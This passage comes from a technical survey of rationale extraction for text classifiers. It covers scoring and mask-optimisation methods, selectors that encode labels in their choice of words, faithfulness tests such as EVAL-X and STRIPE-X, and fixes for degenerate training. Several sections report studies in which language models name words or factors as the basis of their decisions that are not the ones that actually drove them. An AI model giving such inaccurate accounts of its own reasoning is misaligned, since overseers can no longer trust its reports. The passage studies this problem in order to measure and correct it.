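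It also applies only to the new predictor. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the first classifier scored 0.90 and the new predictor scored 0.81, so the two must disagree on a fair number of sentences. Explaining a classifier already in use therefore requires a method that leaves it unchanged.

### Choosing the scoring method separately for each text

The simplest such method stops after step 3 and presents the highest-scoring words as the rationale, but no scoring method is reliable in every setting. *ICE* (2026) found that attention and gradient scores for language models did worse than chance in 18 of 56 English settings that tested them by deleting words. Most of these failures involved gradient scores, which ranked function words at the start of sentences highest.

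In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) therefore let the scoring method, length and shape of the rationale vary from text to text. They built a candidate rationale for every combination, masked each one, and chose the candidate whose masking changed the classifier's output probabilities most. For the hotel review, six scoring methods, two shapes and lengths from one to eight words would give 6 × 2 × 8 = 96 candidates, each requiring a run of the classifier. For long texts, Chrysostomou and Aletras increased the length in steps of 2% of the text instead of one word at a time, which made the search about seven times faster with similar results.

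The table compares this search with the best fixed combination for each measure. Comprehensiveness here is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the rationale is masked, divided by the drop when the whole text is blank. A sufficiency of 0 means the rationale alone supports the prediction no better than a blank text, and 1 means the rationale supports it as well as the full text. Higher scores are better for both measures.

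| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, per text | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The gain in comprehensiveness is partly circular, because the search picks the candidate whose removal changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures that same change. Sufficiency, which the search does not use, fell on all four datasets, partly because the rationales were shorter. When Chrysostomou and Aletras let only the length vary, the average rationale shrank from 20% to 15% of the text on MultiRC and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference.

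Most of the improvement comes from varying the scoring method. With scattered words on MultiRC, varying only the scoring method raised comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.59, varying only the length raised it to 0.46, and varying both raised it to 0.62. A developer can therefore fix the length and shape, compare six candidates per text instead of 96, and keep most of the gain.

### Optimising a mask against the classifier

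Per-text choice can only pick among rationales that some scoring method proposes. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) instead search for the mask directly, using gradient descent to adjust it for one text at a time while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. Their method, MaRC, first appeared in 2023, and they later used its main ideas in their single-transformer model.

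As in the later model, the mask values λ produce a rationale copy and a remainder copy of the text, and each word has a spread σ that smooths the mask. For a class c and a text of n words, the optimisation minimises

−log p(c | rationale copy) + log p(c | remainder copy) + α₁ (Σλᵢ / n)² − α₂ (Σ log σᵢ) / n

The first term falls as the rationale alone becomes more convincing, and the second falls as the remaining text becomes less convincing. The third penalises long rationales, and the fourth favours unbroken passages by rewarding large spreads. Brinner and Zarrieß set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 1.2. They also add random noise at every step to prevent the mask from relying on odd classifier outputs for blended embeddings.

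Suppose the average mask value is 0.25 and the classifier still gives the remainder copy a probability of 0.20 for "positive". Raising the average to 0.35 adds 0.35² − 0.25² = 0.06 to the loss. The total loss still falls if the larger mask lowers the remainder's probability below 0.188, because log 0.20 − log 0.188 is about 0.06. With these settings the mask will usually grow until it covers nearly all the evidence the classifier responds to, including repeated evidence that a merely sufficient rationale could leave out.

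Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier that was 96.5% accurate. In the table, sufficiency is the average drop in probability when only the top-ranked words remain, so lower is better. Occlusion hides five tokens at a time and records the change in the output.

| Method | Token F1 | Whole-passage F1 | Sufficiency (drop) | Comprehensiveness (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
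| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

The lead in token F1 means little. People had marked 31.4% of the words in these reviews on average, so selecting every word would give a precision of about 0.31, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.48. The whole-passage score is better evidence that MaRC finds the kind of passages people mark, though 0.163 is still low. Shapley value sampling was clearly ahead on the two measures of faithfulness, but it needs about 12,500 runs of the classifier to process 25 random orders of a 500-word text. MaRC needs hundreds of runs with gradients, which take two to three minutes per text.

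Removing the remainder term from the loss lowered comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304, and removing the reward for large spreads lowered the whole-passage score from 0.163 to 0.091.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared MaRC with per-text choice on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier, which predicted whether the court had found a violation, had an F1 of 0.77. On the normalised scales, MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness. The corresponding figures were 0.28 and 0.62 for per-text choice, and 0.25 and 0.45 for random scores. However, the methods chose their own rationale lengths, which can affect both measures. In a test that removed the same share of the text for each method and retrained the classifier, per-text choice did better than MaRC, and plain attention scores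 did better than either.

A legal expert then read the rationales for ten cases in which the court had found a violation. For seven of the ten MaRC rationales and nine of the ten from per-text choice, the expert found that the selected text neither supported a violation nor was enough to establish one. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". The researchers had limited each fragment from per-text choice to 2.5% of the document, which may have contributed. High faithfulness scores evidently do not make a rationale readable, and a classifier may depend on fragments a lawyer would consider meaningless.

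### Asking a language model to mark the passages

Researchers can ask a large language model to classify a text and then list the words that decided its answer. This needs no training and no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the list as it would any other text, so the listed words may not be the ones that determined the label. To test the list, researchers delete those words and ask the model to classify the text again.

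*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports such a test for a safety classifier that cites passages of a user's prompt as evidence. Deleting the cited passages lowered the probability of the label "unsafe" in every setting, and the effect grew with each further deletion. Longer deletions tend to have larger effects whatever they remove, so the informative comparison is with deleting other words from the same text.

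Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made this comparison with two versions of Tulu 2, a 2023 model family. Each model named the single most important word in 1,000 short texts with sentiment labels. Hiding that word changed the label in 12.4% of cases for the smaller model and 13.4% for the larger. The researchers also hid every word in turn to find the one with the greatest effect on the probability. Hiding this word changed the label in 34.2% of cases for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. The figures for the named words are therefore low partly because some texts have no single decisive word, but the models also failed to name many words that were decisive.

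Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples of the most influential words helped in five of six combinations of model and task. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller model's rate rose from 19.9% to 45.7%. The exception was the smaller model on news topics, where its rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%. The benefit carried over to lists of any length, where the smaller model's rate on the sentiment texts rose from 21.6% to 45.1%.

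*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports a more favourable result. Its revised version covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Masking the words a model had marked reduced its preference for the correct answer faster than masking the words that gradient-based methods ranked highest. Those methods often gave the most weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens the input.

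However, this comparison favours the marked words. The models marked words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by testing which removals hurt the prediction most. In random order, the marked words had a much weaker effect. The models also explained only their correct answers, so the results do not show whether highlights can reveal the cause of a mistake.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the models rated the risk of 100 synthetic prompts from 1 to 5 and named the three most influential factors from a list of eight, such as profanity or a jailbreak attempt. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, one per factor. The researchers measured how often the rating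 changed when they deleted each risky passage alone, and how often it stayed the same when they deleted all the others instead. In the other task, the models matched 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts, with financial advisers.

| Result, averaged over eight models and settings | Risk rating | Choice of adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and effect of changing the factor | 0.43 | 0.35 |
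| Correlation between stated order and effect of keeping only that factor | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| An unnamed factor had more effect than a named one when changed | 25.8% | 57.6% |
| An unnamed factor had more effect than a named one when kept alone | 8.9% | 58.1% |

The risk ratings look better partly because a model that names three of at most four factors can leave out only one. When 18 facts were available, more than half of the models' answers left out a fact that was more influential than one they named. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose the factors. Without reasoning, 76% of its answers left out a fact that had more effect when kept alone than one they named, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning effort. More reasoning did not consistently improve the order in which the model listed the factors.

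Model size also matters. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that the label they gave it would change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in success rate. Results from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to the largest current models, but Pawar and colleagues found that recent commercial models still make frequent errors.

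*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its answer. In a deletion test, a single changed label is therefore weak evidence that the deleted words mattered. Pawar and colleagues ran each altered input three times, which reduces this problem but still gives only a coarse estimate for any one factor.

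### Cost, access and guarantee

| Method | Training | Cost per text | Access needed | What holds by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | two classifiers, in sequence | a run of each, plus gradients if used for scoring | labelled texts | no word outside the rationale reaches the new predictor |
| Per-text choice | none | from six to hundreds of runs, plus the scoring | probabilities, and for most scoring methods attention weights or gradients | the rationale has the largest measured effect among the candidates |
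| Mask optimisation | none | hundreds of runs with gradients | gradients at the embeddings | nothing beyond a low loss for that text |
| Requested highlights | none | one further request | text in, text out | nothing |

FRESH suits a developer who can replace the classifier and accept some loss of accuracy. If the classifier has to stay, per-text choice with a fixed length takes less computation than mask optimisation, but mask optimisation produces longer and more coherent passages. If a model returns only text, a developer can still check its highlights by deleting them, deleting the same number of other words for comparison, and repeating both several times.

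## When the selection carries the answer instead of the evidence

A predictor that receives only the rationale can still get its answer from how the selector chose the words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example model. A developer first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts. The selector then runs this classifier and selects the first word of the text if the label is "positive" and the first two if it is "negative". Finally, a predictor learns to reproduce the classifier's labels from the selected words. For the hotel review, the rationale would be "We" for "positive" and "We stayed" for "negative". The predictor only has to count words, and the finished model can be as accurate as the ordinary classifier.

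This is an extreme case of encoding, in which the predictor gets the label from which words the selector picks, not from what they mean. The predictor still receives only the rationale, but the reasons for the label lie in the first classifier, which is as opaque as before.

A reader would soon notice that "We stayed" isn't evidence of bad service, so Zheng and colleagues describe a disguised version. The selector again starts from the classifier's label, but picks the three most positive or most negative words in the text, measured by their similarity to a list of sentiment words. If the classifier labels a film review negative because of the director's name, the rationale might still be "dull", "slow" and "weak". A developer could even train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, and nothing in its structure would distinguish it from any other selector.

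Ordinary training might produce something similar. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. Suppose "Iran" predicts negative reviews better than "disappointed" does, and the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, which avoid naming a country as a reason. The selector may then pick "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already led it towards a negative label. To the reader, this looks like an innocent mistake about one word, although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label.

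### Why joint training can favour a code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) proves that the usual training objective can reward encoding. The first result assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than input features, and that the penalty grows with every selected feature. Under these conditions, a model that reaches the optimum selects at most one feature.

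In the proof, the mask serves as a message from the selector to the predictor. For the 40-word hotel review, the selector can choose among 40 masks that each select one word. It could select the first word to signal "positive" and the second to signal "negative", whatever those words are. A flexible predictor can learn this code and predict every label correctly, which minimizes the prediction loss. Selecting the whole sentence about the staff cannot lower that loss, but it selects nine more words, which increases the penalty.

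Real labels are noisy, so Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to probabilities. The selector can use different masks to encode different degrees of certainty, and selecting a second word makes hundreds more masks available. Replacing the per-word penalty with a target length would prevent one-word rationales, but the selector could still use part of the selection as a code and fill the rest with plausible text.

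The result describes the optimum, which training may not reach, but in one experiment training came very close. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a 2018 method that learns a selector and a predictor jointly, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With a single selected pixel per image, the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. The selector can convey the digit through the pixel's position, since one pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits. The researchers had chosen the smallest number of pixels that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's, which seems a sensible way to find short explanations but here produced a model that encodes the digit in the selection.

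The same thing can happen with text because many models blank out the unselected words but leave the selected ones in place, so the predictor can tell their positions. Deleting the unselected words removes the positions, but the predictor can still use the number of selected words, as in Zheng and colleagues' first model, or the choice among words that occur in almost every text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a selector that picks a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". The rationales would look like degeneration, but the choice of punctuation mark would convey the whole prediction.

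### Leaving out the words that decide what matters

A rationale can also consist of real evidence but leave out why that evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood value that indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart help predict whether a patient with chest pain will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, but leave the value itself out of the explanation.

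Their second lemma shows that joint training favours this omission. It assumes that the label comes from a decision tree, in which some features determine the branch and each branch ends in a different set of features. Because the sets differ, the branch can be identified from the selection. Adding a branching feature would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the optimal selection omits it unless the final set also contains it.

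*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) constructs a similar case with short film reviews. Each review describes the writer's day with one adjective and the movie with another, then ends with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". When a review describes an "awful" day and a "brilliant" movie and ends with the reversal, the correct label is "negative" and the decisive adjective is "awful". A rationale that contains only "awful" leads to the right label, but in the review that word describes the day.

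### Traces of encoding in trained text models

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* tests for encoding in practice. It reports the percentage of a model's labels that a separate recurrent network could predict correctly from the mask alone, without seeing any words.

| Dataset | Random guessing | 2016 design | Bastings and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
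| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two classes | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

The masks contain information about the label, but this doesn't prove that the predictors used it. A mask also reveals the text's length and the evidence's position, and both can differ between classes even when the selector isn't encoding the label. A second test has a better baseline because it compares features of the rationale with the same features of the full text. It predicts the label from length and counts of capital letters, commas, dashes and a few other characters. On AG News, these features gave 46.8% for the 2016 design, 47.7% for Bastings and colleagues' design and 43.3% for FRESH, compared with 41.4% for the full text. Selection had therefore made the superficial features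 more informative.

FRESH has lower figures on three of the four datasets in the table, perhaps because its selector and predictor train separately and cannot develop a code together. But separate training does not rule out encoding. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model that predicts as well as possible and gives its largest attention weight to the decisive input, never to the input that makes it decisive. Selecting the input with the highest weight is therefore a form of encoding, even though no selector was trained.

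### Random masks as a test and a remedy

Training a fresh predictor on a model's rationales doesn't expose encoding, because the fresh predictor can learn the code too. EVAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, avoids this by training its predictor on randomly masked texts, in which each word has an even chance of being kept or removed. These masks don't depend on the text, so they carry no information about the label, and the predictor can learn only from the words that remain. To test a selector, the developer runs this predictor on the selector's rationales. If the rationale is "We", the predictor's accuracy falls to about the level of guessing, because the predictor has learned that the word is almost unrelated to service.

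REAL-X uses the same idea to prevent encoding. Its predictor also learns from random masks only. The selector learns to pick features from which this predictor gives the correct label a high probability, with a penalty for each feature picked. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it cannot learn to infer the label from which features were picked. The table shows the results on the handwritten digits. INVASE is another joint method, and the joint baseline uses the same optimisation procedure and penalty as REAL-X.

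| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Joint baseline | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays that showed either an enlarged heart or a normal one, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of these images by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, the joint baseline, had 2.29.

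Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data in which one of eleven features determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the joint methods selected it for between 24% and 62% of the inputs, depending on the method and dataset. EVAL-X scores barely reflected this difference. On one dataset, INVASE selected the deciding feature only 41% of the time, yet its accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 66.8% under EVAL-X. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the selection includes every important feature.

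Short rationales are an additional problem for text, because a predictor trained on random masks rarely sees inputs as short as the sentence about the staff. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of 40 words, only about one mask in 900 leaves ten or fewer. A low score could then mean that the predictor is bad at short texts rather than that the selector is encoding the answer in its choice of words. Any mask drawn independently of the text avoids this encoding, so a developer can vary the share of hidden words and include many short selections.

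### How encoding can pass the test

Hsia and colleagues set out to get high EVAL-X scores with rationales that reveal nothing about the classifier. For each film review, they took only the predicted label from the classifier and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%, almost equal to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. They counted a method as caught only if accuracy dropped by more than 10%, so both selections passed.

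The EVAL-X result was partly correct, since words typical of negative reviews do predict negative reviews. But EVAL-X measures how well the selected words support a label, which reveals little about how a particular classifier arrived at that label. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector would probably pass the test for the same reason.

Puli and colleagues define encoding in a way that covers the disguised cases too. Let v be the selected positions and a the words found there. A selector encodes if, for selections that occur with more than zero probability,

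P(label | the words at v are a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(label | the words at v are a)

Their numerical example has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, which can stand for the two adjectives and the closing sentence of the film reviews. The label agrees with the adjective that the closing sentence points to 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that the first adjective is positive should give "positive" a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 if the closing sentence points to that adjective and 0.5 if it points to the other. Learning that the selector chose the first adjective should raise that probability by 0.2, to 0.9.

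If the two probabilities are equal, the rationale contains every informative input that influenced the selection. That alone does not make it a good rationale, because a selector that always picks the third word of a text also avoids encoding the answer in its selection.

With this definition, Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. The trouble starts when a length limit puts that score out of reach. EVAL-X can use the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better:

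| Selection in the example | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant adjective and closing sentence | −0.33 | no |
| Relevant adjective only | −0.44 | yes |
| Always the first adjective | −0.61 | no |
| Always the closing sentence | −0.69 | no |

If the rationale may contain only one feature, encoding the answer gives the highest score. Random masks cannot prevent this, because encoding works even if the predictor never learns a code. When the predictor sees a positive first adjective, it always gives the positive label a probability of 0.7, but the selector uses the closing sentence to pick an adjective that matches the label 90% of the time. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it encoded the answer in at least 80% of the examples in simulated data. When they limited it to one of four image patches, it did so for every picture in a dataset of cats and dogs.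 In Jethani and colleagues' experiment, where REAL-X could choose several features, it selected the deciding feature every time. Developers who use it for text should therefore avoid setting the rationale length too low.

Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a multiple of the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected words. They estimate this information with a model that predicts from the words at v whether the selector chose v, once with the label and once without. If the label improves the prediction, the selection encodes. With a large enough multiple, every selection that encodes scores below every selection that doesn't. In a task with two equally common classes, a score below −0.69 then signals encoding, because −0.69 is the score for ignoring the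 text and a selection that doesn't encode can't score lower.

They used STRIPE-X to test Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the reviews with two adjectives. The prompt told the model to predict the sentiment and select all the words it based this on. The score, calculated from only the five most common selections, was −2.78. In more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective this was. This omission is easy to see in artificial reviews but would be much harder to detect in natural ones, where the same selection rarely occurs twice and the estimate depends heavily on how well the guessing model generalises. The researchers warn that a badly estimated penalty can also give a low score to rationales whose selection does not carry the answer.

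### Can people follow the selector?

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale is an explanation only if people understand how the selector chose it. Otherwise, accepting the rationale is no different from accepting the label of an unexplained classifier. To see how predictable selectors are, they trained Bastings and colleagues' design and the 2016 design on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then replaced single nouns, verbs or adjectives in the test sentences with close equivalents, such as "piece" with "slice". Graduate students checked 100 of the replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

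When replacing a word left the model's label unchanged, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings and colleagues' design and in 22.6% for the 2016 design. Usually only one word entered or left the rationale. In the 2016 design, 78.3% of these changes affected the replaced word, while in Bastings and colleagues' design more than 70% affected other words, often five or more words away.

The rate is higher for Bastings and colleagues' design partly because Zheng and colleagues counted even its smallest fractional mask values as selected, so a slight shift from zero registers as a change. Some replacements were also ungrammatical, such as "have" for "has". Even so, the finding that a synonym can alter the selection several words away should worry anyone who wants to explain to users why a word is or isn't highlighted.

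In a small user study, graduate students with machine-learning knowledge saw ten examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. For 20 further cases, they then had to choose which of two pairs of selections was the model's. They were right in 45 of 80 answers, where guessing would give 40 on average. Guessing would produce 45 or more about one time in six, but the result is also compatible with a true success rate of about two in three. The task was also demanding, because users rarely need to predict the effect of a synonym. Both experiments show that these selectors are hard to predict, but not that they encode the answer, since a selector can be erratic about neutral words and still pass on the real evidence.

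### Selecting before or after the prediction

Zheng and colleagues want the selector to gather the relevant evidence for every class, without favouring any, before the predictor weighs it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg take the opposite position, arguing that nobody can ensure this division of labour when the selector learns from the labels. Their example is a long product review that mixes praise and complaints about a book holder. If the selector passes on only the word "nice", it has already weighed the two sides, and the predictor can only reproduce that decision. A user who suspects that the holder's sturdiness influenced the label cannot check. To work like a neutral summariser, the selector would have to be cut off from the final task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model.

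One remedy is to have a classifier label the full text before a selector picks a rationale for that label. The same classifier must then assign the same label to the rationale alone. Because the prediction comes first, the selector cannot influence it by encoding the label in the words it selects, and accuracy does not fall. The check guarantees that the rationale supports the label, but not that it includes all the evidence the classifier used.

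Zheng and colleagues object that the procedure runs the classifier on texts with missing words. If the classifier was trained only on complete sentences, its output on fragments may be arbitrary, and passing the check would mean little. Jacovi and Goldberg's own version partly answers this objection because it also trains the classifier on randomly masked texts, much as EVAL-X does. The objection still applies fully to a classifier already in use that has only processed whole documents.

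Many different rationales can pass even a reliable check. In the review of the film about Iran, "disappointed" would pass if the classifier labels that word alone as negative, even though "Iran" determined the label of the full review. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the full text would reveal this. A developer who selects the rationale after the classifier makes its prediction should therefore also test changes to the words outside the rationale.

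## Training objectives that steer the selector toward real evidence

Training the selector and predictor together can produce worthless rationales even when real evidence would give a lower loss, a failure called degeneration. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a beer review with a negative label for aroma, which complains that "stale cereal grains dominate" the smell. The 2016 design selected only a single hyphen from this review and still predicted the label correctly. The data can cause a separate problem, because the selector may select text that merely correlates with the label instead of the real evidence.

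### How the selector and predictor trap each other

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the selector can get stuck choosing the wrong text, a problem called interlocking. The predictor trains only on the text that the selector passes on. If the selector passes on the wrong sentence, the predictor gets better at using it but stays bad at using the right one, so switching to the right sentence would raise the loss.

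Their example is a text with two sentences, of which A is more informative than B. The table shows the loss for each combination:

| | Predictor trained on A | Predictor trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1. But once both networks have settled on B, with a loss of 2, neither can lower the loss by switching alone. If only the selector switches to A, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20.

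Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. If the selector picks A with probability p, the average loss is 20 − 19p with the first predictor and 2 + 8p with the second. If training always switches to the better of these two predictors, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts below 2/3 therefore moves towards p = 0 and ends up always picking the worse sentence.

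Yu and colleagues prove that the loss has this shape in general. With a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The minimum of many linear functions is concave, so it can have low points at several corners, and at each corner the selector always makes the same selection.

One experiment tested whether real models fall into the trap by training the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training. That sentence is usually about appearance and contains the evidence on palate in only 0.2% of the test reviews. After 20 rounds of this pretraining, the 2016 design selected the first sentence of every review. Its token F1 for palate was 0.6 out of 100, but it still classified 75.6% of the reviews correctly.

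In a second test, each review began with a comma or a full stop, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. The real evidence allows higher accuracy than 80%, but the 2016 design selected the first sentence in 99.9% of the aroma reviews. Its accuracy was 83.3% and its token F1 was only 3.4.

### A second predictor

An earlier repair checks what the selector leaves out. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, add a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is penalised unless this predictor does clearly worse than the main one:

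penalty = max(loss from the rationale − loss from the rest + h, 0)

Here h is the required gap between the two predictors' losses. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector picks only the hyphen. The main predictor has learned to use the hyphen and has a loss of 0.1. The complement predictor can use the remark about stale cereal and also has a loss of 0.1, so the penalty is 0.5. If the selector picks the remark instead and the complement predictor's loss rises to 0.7, the penalty falls to zero.

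Yu and colleagues also gave the selector the label that a classifier predicts from the full text. The selector can then pick words that support that label, but it can also more easily encode the label in its choice of words, so they consider the complement predictor essential in this version. They prove that sufficient, comprehensive and compact rationales minimise the full objective, but training may not find them.

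In the 2021 comparison, the complement predictor made little difference on ordinary beer reviews. Relative to the 2016 design, token F1 went from 72.8 to 68.2 for appearance, from 65.9 to 66.7 for aroma and from 51.0 to 50.3 for palate. On film reviews, token F1 rose from 24.1 to 28.0.

The 2021 study's method, A2R, adds a second, "soft" predictor. The selector gives every sentence or word a weight. The soft predictor receives the full text, weighted accordingly, while the ordinary predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights. The selector learns from the soft predictor's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictions. The developer discards the soft predictor after training, so the final prediction depends only on the rationale.

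Because the soft predictor processes every sentence, it can learn to use evidence that the selector currently ranks low. Under certain assumptions, its loss is convex in the sentence weights, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum over those weights. The weights alone would explain the prediction poorly, because the loss is usually lowest when they are spread over several sentences. The penalty on disagreement counters this by favouring weights for which the selected part is enough to make the prediction.

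On ordinary beer reviews, A2R scored 72.9 for appearance, 70.0 for aroma and 58.0 for palate. Its gains over the 2016 design were in aroma and palate. For those two aspects, the older design selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during its first rounds of training. On film reviews, A2R scored 34.9.

### One encoder for both networks

Liu and colleagues found that the 2016 design usually selected better rationales when its predictor learned more slowly than its selector. It performed best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A slower predictor adapts less to bad rationales, but finding the right ratio takes many training runs.

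The alternative, FR, uses the same encoder, the part that turns tokens into vectors, in both the selector and the predictor. The encoder first processes the full text, and a small layer turns each token's vector into a selection probability. The selected tokens then go through the same encoder, and another small layer predicts the label. Since the encoder also has to process full reviews, it cannot adapt only to the hyphens and commas that an untrained selector happens to pick.

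Liu and colleagues offer a proof that a perfectly trained FR model gives the same output for any rationale made only of uninformative words. One step assumes that two token vectors are equal because a layer turns them into the same selection probability. This does not follow, since many different vectors can produce the same probability. The case for FR therefore rests on experiments, including a repeat of the misleading training on first sentences:

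| Aspect and rounds of misleading training | 2016 design | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 |

The first two columns come from the 2021 study, whose models selected whole sentences, while FR selected individual words. Small differences in token F1 therefore mean little, but the other two models clearly collapsed on palate. Yu and colleagues found that soft weights without the penalty on disagreement also failed in that setting. They suspect that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients almost vanished.

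Liu and colleagues also tested a selector with a biased starting point. Before joint training, they trained it to select or omit the first word depending on the label, until that choice matched the label in about three quarters of the reviews. After joint training on palate, the 2016 design had an accuracy of 87.6% and a token F1 of 8.8, while FR had an accuracy of 84.8% and a token F1 of 51.0. Choosing between them by accuracy alone would have favored the model with much worse rationales.

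In tests without deliberate misleading, FR scored 82.8 for appearance, 73.4 for aroma and 67.0 for palate, compared with 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5 for the 2016 design. Its token F1 was also higher on all three hotel aspects, but its accuracy was lower on location (93.5% against 97.5%) and service (94.5% against 97.5%). FR is a sensible first choice because it needs no additional network, but according to the FR paper, combining it with other repairs may not be straightforward.

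### Attacking the predictor to find empty clues

Wei Liu, the first author of the FR study, also led the work on the next three methods. The first, A2I ("attack to inspection and instruction"), starts from an experiment on beer aroma. Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to meet the targets for length and unbroken passages, with no reward for finding evidence, and it picked what amounted to a random 10% of the words. A predictor trained on these words still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% when given the same words.

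The 58% probably understates how much information the words carry, because the second predictor had never trained on fragments. The 95% must also include a good deal of memorisation, since the first predictor did much worse on validation reviews. But memorisation is a problem in joint training too, because the selector learns from the training loss, which can be low even when the selected words have nothing to do with aroma.

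Liu and colleagues add that selection can create a correlation even in clean data. Suppose every review contains a full stop, and half of the reviews are positive. A full stop then carries no information about the label. But if an untrained selector happens to pick it in 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, 75% of the rationales with a full stop come from positive reviews. The predictor learns this correlation, which rewards the selector for picking full stops in positive reviews even more often.

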